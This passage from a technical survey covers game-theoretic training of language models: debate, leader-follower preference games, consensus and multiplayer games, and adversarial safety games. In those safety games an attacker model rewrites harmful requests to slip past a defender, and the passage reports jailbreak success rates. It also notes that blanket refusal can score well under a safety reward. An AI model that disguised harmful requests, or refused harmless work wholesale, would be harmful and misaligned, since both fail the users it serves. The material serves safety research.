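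Some well-known negative results are about a different technique that researchers also call debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and often take a vote. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and others, which found that this technique was no better for reasoning than a majority vote among the same number of independent responses. The technique aims to improve an answer at the time of use. It doesn't train the models or have them compete for a judge's verdict, so these results don't test the debate game.

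### How close debaters come to equilibrium

None of these experiments measures the duality gap of a trained pair of debaters. For a game with separate roles, the gap is the most Alice could gain by changing only her own strategy, plus the most Bob could gain by changing only his. Buhl and colleagues propose freezing Alice and training Bob further, which would give a lower bound on the gap. If Alice's win rate fell from 60% to 45%, the gap would be at least 15 percentage points.

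Kenton and colleagues ran a weaker test. They had versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training, at most 5% of the training run apart, debate each other. Later versions of Alice beat the same Bob more often until about 40% of the way through training, while Bob stopped improving consistently after about 25%. The researchers saw no clear cycles after that.

This is evidence that training settled down, but not that it reached an equilibrium. Every opponent came from nearly the same stage of the same run, so they probably shared many habits, and a new Bob might find a criticism that none of them had tried. The word limit or the learning algorithm could also have kept both players from improving further. Arnesen and colleagues held tournaments among versions of their debaters, which also measured relative skill, not how each debater would do against the best possible reply.

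Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob against a frozen Alice, but with different rewards. In one version, they rewarded him for judging her answer correctly, and he learned to do this reasonably well. In another, they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and he improved only slowly. Neither version rewarded him for winning the debate, so the experiments didn't measure how much a new opponent could gain. They do show that Bob can recognise errors without being able to persuade this judge of them, which could keep debate's accuracy below that of training on correct answers.

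The selection experiment by Arcadia Alignment used 50 criticisms for each solution, so a computer could find the critic's best reply among them by checking each one. This would give an exact answer for that small version of the game, but only a lower bound on how much a critic could gain in the full game, because a better criticism might exist outside the sample. The researchers looked at how selection affected accuracy and did not report a duality gap.

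In earlier theoretical work, *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies equilibrium in games with N possible moves, where N is far too large to list. It assumes access to an optimisation oracle, a procedure that returns the best reply to an opponent's past moves. Even if the oracle always returns the exact best reply, any efficient algorithm's regret still grows like √N in the worst case.

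Adding random noise to the payoffs before finding the best reply solves this problem. After T rounds, total regret is at most proportional to √(T ln N), so regret per round falls toward zero. If both debaters use this method in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches equilibrium, as in the no-regret argument for the preference game. The logarithm keeps the bound manageable even when N is the number of possible texts, but the theorem assumes an oracle that can search all of them.

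Chen and colleagues tested whether noise helps debate, using 100 of the easier QuALITY questions. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge, with the story hidden from the judge. They added noise to the judge's scores before showing them to the debaters, made the debaters sample their words at random, or did both. Doing both increased the share of correct verdicts, with a one-sided p-value of 0.045.

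That result would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing three kinds of noise. It also does not show that the debaters came closer to equilibrium, because GPT-3.5 is not guaranteed to find best replies, the debaters defended assigned answers, and the researchers measured the judge's verdicts without testing how much either debater could gain by changing strategy.

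## Games with ordered moves, unequal roles or more players

In the preference game, two players with the same role move at the same time, and each can gain only what the other loses. Other games for training language models drop one or more of these assumptions. They fit some situations better, such as when a user asks for a second attempt, but the 50% guarantee usually holds only in part.

### A leader and a follower

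In Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback, a method by Pásztor and colleagues, the follower sees the leader's answer before writing its own, so the moves are no longer simultaneous. The payoffs still add up to 1, but the roles are unequal. The follower can always get 1/2 by copying the leader's answer, so the leader can never guarantee itself more than 1/2.

The leader picks the response with the best worst-case pairwise result, so it answers B in the A, B, C game. Voting theorists call this the minimax rule. If there is a Condorcet winner, the leader picks it, because its worst result is 1/2, which occurs when the follower copies it. The equilibrium policy of the preference game also picks the Condorcet winner when there is one.

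Without a Condorcet winner, the two games can have very different solutions. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.9, and a fourth response, D, loses to each of them with probability 0.55. The leader chooses D because its lowest win probability is 0.45, compared with 0.1 for each of the others. The equilibrium policy of the preference game mixes the other three equally and never gives D, which wins against that mixture with probability only 0.45.

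Pásztor and colleagues consider a definite answer an advantage where consistency matters. But a small change in the mix of annotators can change the leader's answer completely. In their main example, there are three types of annotator. From best to worst, the first type ranks the responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If no type is a majority, the leader gives the favourite response of the most common type. With shares of 34%, 33% and 33%, it always answers A. If the shares change to 32%, 35% and 33%, it always answers B, while the probabilities in the preference game's equilibrium change by at most four percentage points.

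In practice, both players also pay a KL penalty, with strength τ_L for the leader and τ_F for the follower. Pásztor and colleagues prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. We can find it by working backwards. The follower's best policy multiplies the probability of each reply y' under its reference policy by exp(P(y' ≻ y)/τ_F) and rescales. Substituting this policy into the leader's payoff gives each answer y a score:

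s(y) = −τ_F · log(average of exp(−P(y ≻ y')/τ_F)),

where the average is over replies from the follower's reference policy. This score is a softened version of y's worst-case win rate. The leader maximises its average score minus its own KL penalty, which is the RLHF problem with s as the reward. With uniform reference policies and τ_L = τ_F = 0.1, the scores of A, B and C are 0.39, 0.48 and 0.21, and the leader gives them 29%, 67% and 4% of the time. The regularised equilibrium of the preference game, at the same τ, gives them 42%, 43% and 15% of the time.

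A language model has too many possible replies for these scores to be computed, so Pásztor and colleagues use an algorithm called StackelbergGDA (GDA stands for gradient descent ascent). Each step adjusts the leader to raise its payoff and the follower to lower it. The follower has a higher learning rate so it can keep up as the leader changes. One model plays both roles. As the follower, it receives the original prompt, the leader's answer and a request to improve that answer. The convergence guarantee covers only the average policies.

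### What the follower learns

Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, using a preference model based on HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 human-rated dialogues. They compared StackelbergGDA with Nash-MD-PG and with RLOO, a reward-based method. According to the preference model, the leader's answers beat the starting model's 73.4% of the time, compared with 72.1% for Nash-MD-PG's answers. The leader's answers beat Nash-MD-PG's only 50.3% of the time, so training with a follower didn't noticeably improve the first answer.

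The advantage came from the second answer. The table shows how often the preference model preferred a revised answer to the original, for each combination of models.

| Model that revises | Starting model's answers | RLOO's answers | Nash-MD-PG's answers | Leader's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.9% | 44.3% | 36.3% | 36.2% |
| RLOO | 53.4% | 40.3% | 36.9% | 36.0% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 70.8% | 60.0% | 49.3% | 47.6% |
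| StackelbergGDA | 80.3% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 60.6% |

StackelbergGDA improved answers from models it had never trained with, while Nash-MD-PG couldn't improve its own. However, only StackelbergGDA had been trained to revise. The results show that training a model to revise works better than only prompting it to. They don't show that the leader has to be trained at the same time, which could be tested by training a follower to revise a fixed model's answers.

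They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, with a 70-billion-parameter judge. The table includes a public model that other researchers trained from the same starting point with DPO, using answers and feedback from stronger models. IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, plain | IFEval |
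|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |

The follower has a higher win rate than DPO after correcting for length, but a lower one before. The follower also breaks more instructions than the leader. Training probably didn't cause this, because the starting model's IFEval score already fell to 59.9% when it had to revise an answer. Pásztor and colleagues suggest the longer prompt may be the cause.

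They also propose using the follower to find a response that suits a particular user. If the three types of annotator are equally common, three independent draws from the preference game's equilibrium include the user's favourite 70% of the time. Three answers from the leader and follower always include it, because each revision moves to the next response in the cycle. As with Koriyama and Liang's Markov chain, drawing at random without repeating a response would work just as well. The method also depends on the cycle, because if there is a Condorcet winner, the follower's best reply to it is the same response. Without a KL penalty, a user who dislikes that response never sees another.

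### A prompt writer against a responder

The two players can also have different tasks. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, train one model to write prompts and another to answer them. The prompt writer μ looks for prompts that the responder π handles badly. The responder maximises, and the prompt writer minimises,

J(π, μ) = average of (r(x, y) − D(x)),

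where μ writes the prompt x, π writes the response y, and r is a reward model's score. The diversity bonus D(x) is higher for prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording and meaning.

This game is zero-sum, so the minimax theorem applies. But it isn't symmetric, so its value needn't be 1/2 and one policy can't play both sides. Zheng and colleagues prove that after T rounds the average policies have a duality gap of at most a constant times 1/√T. The proof assumes that both players solve each round's problem exactly. In practice, Zheng and colleagues use approximate updates and keep the final policies instead of the averages.

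The equilibrium is simple because the responder has a dominant strategy, which is to give the highest-scoring response to every prompt. A policy stored as a table with a separate entry for each prompt could learn this strategy without an opponent, from any training set that covered every prompt. The case for a prompt writer is therefore practical. A real model can't train on every prompt, and the prompt writer directs the model's limited training towards its current weaknesses.

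Without the diversity bonus, the prompt writer converges to a single prompt, the one whose best response scores lowest. Zheng and colleagues also analyse a version with an entropy bonus of strength γ, which rewards spreading probability over many prompts. If V(x) is the highest possible score on prompt x, the equilibrium probability of x is proportional to exp(−V(x)/γ). For example, if γ = 0.5 and three prompts have best scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the prompt writer uses them roughly 22%, 27% and 50% of the time.

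Zheng and colleagues applied the game to safety, where r is the probability that a classifier rates the response as safe. The table shows how often harmful prompts from four test sets got an unsafe response.

| Training | Anthropic's red-teaming data | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Salad-Bench jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 23.4% |
| RLHF on fixed prompts | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% | 16.7% |
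| Game without diversity bonus | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% | 15.4% |
| Game with diversity bonus | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% | 10.4% |

An adaptive opponent alone lowered the rates by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points compared with RLHF. The diversity bonus lowered them by another 4 to 8 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than from competition. The reward also has a serious gap in that blanket refusal is close to optimal, since a responder that refused every request would almost always be rated "safe".

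### Why safety training may not be zero-sum

AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, uses both harmless and harmful requests. The attacker rewrites a request without changing its meaning, and the defender sees only the rewritten version. The defender should help with a harmless request and deflect a harmful one by offering safe, related information instead.

The paper argues that a zero-sum version of the game would make the attacker's task too easy. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, it can win by confusing the defender into producing gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection. The defender would then get practice against confusing prompts but not against disguised requests. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as benign or a benign one as harmful.

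| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal if zero-sum | Attacker's goal in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Help | Anything unhelpful, including gibberish | Deflection |
| Harmful | Deflect | Anything but a good deflection, including gibberish | Help |

A judge compares two of the defender's responses to the same rewritten request, and the defender learns to prefer the winner. The judge also compares two of the attacker's rewrites, along with the defender's responses to them. A rewrite that changes the meaning of the request loses to one that preserves it. Each comparison is between two attempts by the same player, unlike in the preference game.

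In AdvGame, the attacker and the defender are separate models. An earlier method, Self-RedTeam, uses one model for both roles and zero-sum payoffs. The AdvGame paper argues that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. A safe model may also refuse to play the attacker.

The proof that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium treats the defender as if it knew the original request. Its best response to each rewrite then wouldn't depend on the attacker's policy, and the KL penalties would leave each player with exactly one best policy. But in practice the defender sees only the rewrite. If the same text could come from a harmless or a harmful request, the best response depends on how often the attacker uses it for each, so the proof doesn't cover the game that the models actually play.

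The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on three safety benchmarks. The last three rows each change one feature of the full method.

| Method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame trained on numerical scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame, full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
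| Attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The most important part of the full method is drawing training samples from a slowly changing average of each model's recent weights rather than from its latest version. Pairwise judging also matters a great deal. Letting the attacker learn helps less than either, but it still helps, especially on WildJailbreak.

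These experiments don't isolate the effect of the attacker's payoff. The version trained on numerical scores is the closest to Self-RedTeam, but it uses separate models as well as different payoffs. The argument about gibberish is plausible, but testing it would take two runs that differ only in the attacker's payoff.

Qwen became safer with little loss of usefulness. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 71.8%, and its compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless requests fell from 100% to 94.4%. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters also became safer, with its attack success rate on WildJailbreak falling from 58.6% to 6.4%, but its compliance with harmless requests fell further than Qwen's, from 98.8% to 69.9%.

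The defender was also safer against attacks that adapt to it. Training reduced the success rates of two methods that write readable attacks on the Qwen model from 45.0% and 48.8% to 7.2% and 10.0%. A method whose attacks aren't readable text still succeeded 25.3% of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's KL penalties keep its attacker's text close to ordinary language, so the defender didn't train against unreadable attacks.

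### Players who gain by agreeing

In *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023), the players have the same payoff instead of opposing ones. The game addresses a common inconsistency, in which a language model gives one answer to a question but rates a different answer as correct. It turns these two uses of the model into two players:

1. A fair coin toss selects "correct" or "incorrect".
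2. The generator sees the result and picks an answer from a fixed list.
3. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses the result of the toss.
4. Both players earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The players earn the most when they agree on which answers count as correct, even if those answers are false. Jacob and colleagues use the example of asking where Barack Obama was born. The generator might say "Nairobi" for "correct" and "Honolulu" for "incorrect", and the discriminator might interpret the answers the same way. Both players then earn 1 every time, so neither can gain by changing strategy, just as in the truthful equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the generator ignores the coin and the discriminator always guesses "correct", so each earns 1/2 on average.

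The equilibria here are therefore not interchangeable, unlike those of constant-sum games. A generator from the truthful equilibrium paired with a discriminator from the Nairobi equilibrium would get a payoff of zero.

Jacob and colleagues choose among the equilibria by adding a KL penalty that pulls each player towards the language model's original behaviour. Suppose that the model initially leans towards the truth, Honolulu, in both roles, so that the generator picks the right answer for each coin result 60% of the time and the discriminator interprets each answer correctly 60% of the time. With a penalty of strength λ = 0.1, the value that Jacob and colleagues use, there is an equilibrium in which both players follow the truthful convention 99.5% of the time.

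Even with the penalty, this example has a second equilibrium, in which both players follow the Nairobi convention about 99% of the time. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on where learning starts, and the method starts from the original model. With λ above 1/4, only the truthful equilibrium remains, but agreement is weaker, and at λ = 0.5 the players follow the truthful convention only 68% of the time. If the model had leaned towards Nairobi in both roles, the same process would have made it confidently wrong. The game can make a model consistent and amplify a weak shared signal, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes in both roles.

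Equilibrium-Ranking changes how a model selects answers without training it. Jacob and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds of no-regret learning for each question. This procedure guarantees that average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player could gain by committing in advance to a single strategy. This is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. They report that the method made LLaMA-7B more accurate than the much larger LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B on several question-answering benchmarks. These models are old, but the comparison shows that consistency between a model's two uses can sometimes compensate for a large difference in size.

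### More than two players

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO), by Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), has n policies compete at once to prevent a policy from adapting too closely to one opponent. Each round updates a policy by taking the geometric average of the other players' policies and multiplying each response's probability by exp(η · w), where w is the response's average win rate against those players.

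If all the policies start identical, they stay identical, and this update is ordinary multiplicative weights. The symmetric equilibrium is also the same as with two players, because when every opponent uses π*, the average win rate against them is the win rate against π*. Extra players can affect training only if they differ from one another. In the practical version of MNPO, the opponents are earlier versions of the model, with different weights.

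The equilibrium can change if people choose among all n responses at once, as in MNPO's formal objective. For example, suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y. Three players each give one response, and each person picks a favourite, choosing at random between identical copies. If everyone answers X, each player wins a third of the time. A player who switches to Y wins 40% of the time, so always answering X is no longer an equilibrium, even though X is the Condorcet winner. At the symmetric equilibrium, each player answers X 80% of the time and Y 20% of the time.

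This equilibrium doesn't protect a player from the other two. If one of them always answers X and the other always answers Y, a player using the 80% mixture wins only 28% of the time, less than its equilibrium share of a third. In a two-player constant-sum game, an equilibrium policy earns at least the value of the game against any opponent. With three players, two can gain together at the third's expense, even when the payoffs sum to 1.

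The example depends on how people choose from a group. Wu, Huang and colleagues also use the Luce model from the earlier discussion of Condorcet cycles. Under that model, the highest-scoring response remains dominant with any number of players.

MNPO's measure of distance from equilibrium is also weaker than the ordinary duality gap. It is the most that a policy could gain by changing while its opponents stay fixed, so it depends on the choice of opponents. In the A, B, C game, if every opponent always answers C, a policy that always answers B has a gap of zero, yet an opponent that answers A would beat it 60% of the time. The ordinary duality gap would include that opponent.

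Wu, Huang and colleagues prove that if all players face the same preference model, the average policy approaches equilibrium with an error proportional to 1/√T. They also propose a version with several preference models, which could represent different groups of annotators. This version addresses their main motivation, the variety of human preferences, more directly, but it has no such guarantee. They report that MNPO outperformed existing two-player methods on instruction-following benchmarks.

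### Players who avoid risk

The preference game scores a policy by its average win rate, which can't distinguish steady results from a mix of easy wins and bad losses. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a risk measure, which gives bad outcomes more weight. A common risk measure averages only the worst fraction of outcomes.

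This game generally isn't constant-sum. Suppose each player in the A, B, C game values a response by averaging the worst half of its results against the opponent's possible responses. If the first player always answers A and the second answers B or C equally often, A wins with probability 0.6 or 0.3, so the first player's value is 0.3. The second player faces no uncertainty about its opponent, so its value is its ordinary win rate, 0.55. The values add up to 0.85, whereas they would add up to 1 if both players gave fixed responses.

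Horwitz and colleagues acknowledge that the players' values needn't add up to a constant, but they say that the constant-sum structure still holds for the "risk-adjusted payoff operators", the functions that assign a value to each response. Their lemma shows something closer to symmetry, which is that both players would assign the same value to each response, apart from a constant, if they faced the same opponent. This is enough for them to prove that the players have the same policy at equilibrium, so developers need to train only one model. Their result on fast convergence also requires the KL penalty to be strong enough compared with the distortion that risk aversion introduces.

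Risk aversion has much the same effect as moving first. Horwitz and colleagues analyse risk measures including the entropic risk measure, under which a response's value has the same formula as the Stackelberg leader's score s(y), except that the average is over the opponent's policy instead of the follower's reference policy. An extremely risk-averse player values each response by its worst possible result, as if the opponent could see the response before replying.

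In the A, B, C game, those values are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy answers A, B and C about 26%, 71% and 4% of the time. This policy wins 43.6% of the time against an opponent that always answers A, while the ordinary regularised equilibrium never wins less than 48.3% of the time. Avoiding risk from the opponent's random choices can therefore make a policy easier for an adaptive opponent to exploit.

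This kind of risk aversion also does not address all the harms that motivate the work. Horwitz and colleagues are concerned about responses that most people like but a few find harmful. Their main analysis, however, considers uncertainty about the opponent's response after the preference model has averaged over people. If half the population loves a response and half hates it, the preference model can give it the same 50% win rate as a response that leaves everyone indifferent. Distinguishing the two responses requires a risk measure over people, which the framework also allows.

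Risk is also harder to estimate than an average. A small sample often misses rare bad outcomes, and further training with samples of the same size doesn't remove the resulting bias. Horwitz and colleagues add a second learner that estimates the bias and subtracts it. In a simulated game with 15 samples per step, this reduced the remaining squared error from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. They also report that risk-averse training made language models' responses safer in their experiments, without a statistically significant drop in the preference win rate.
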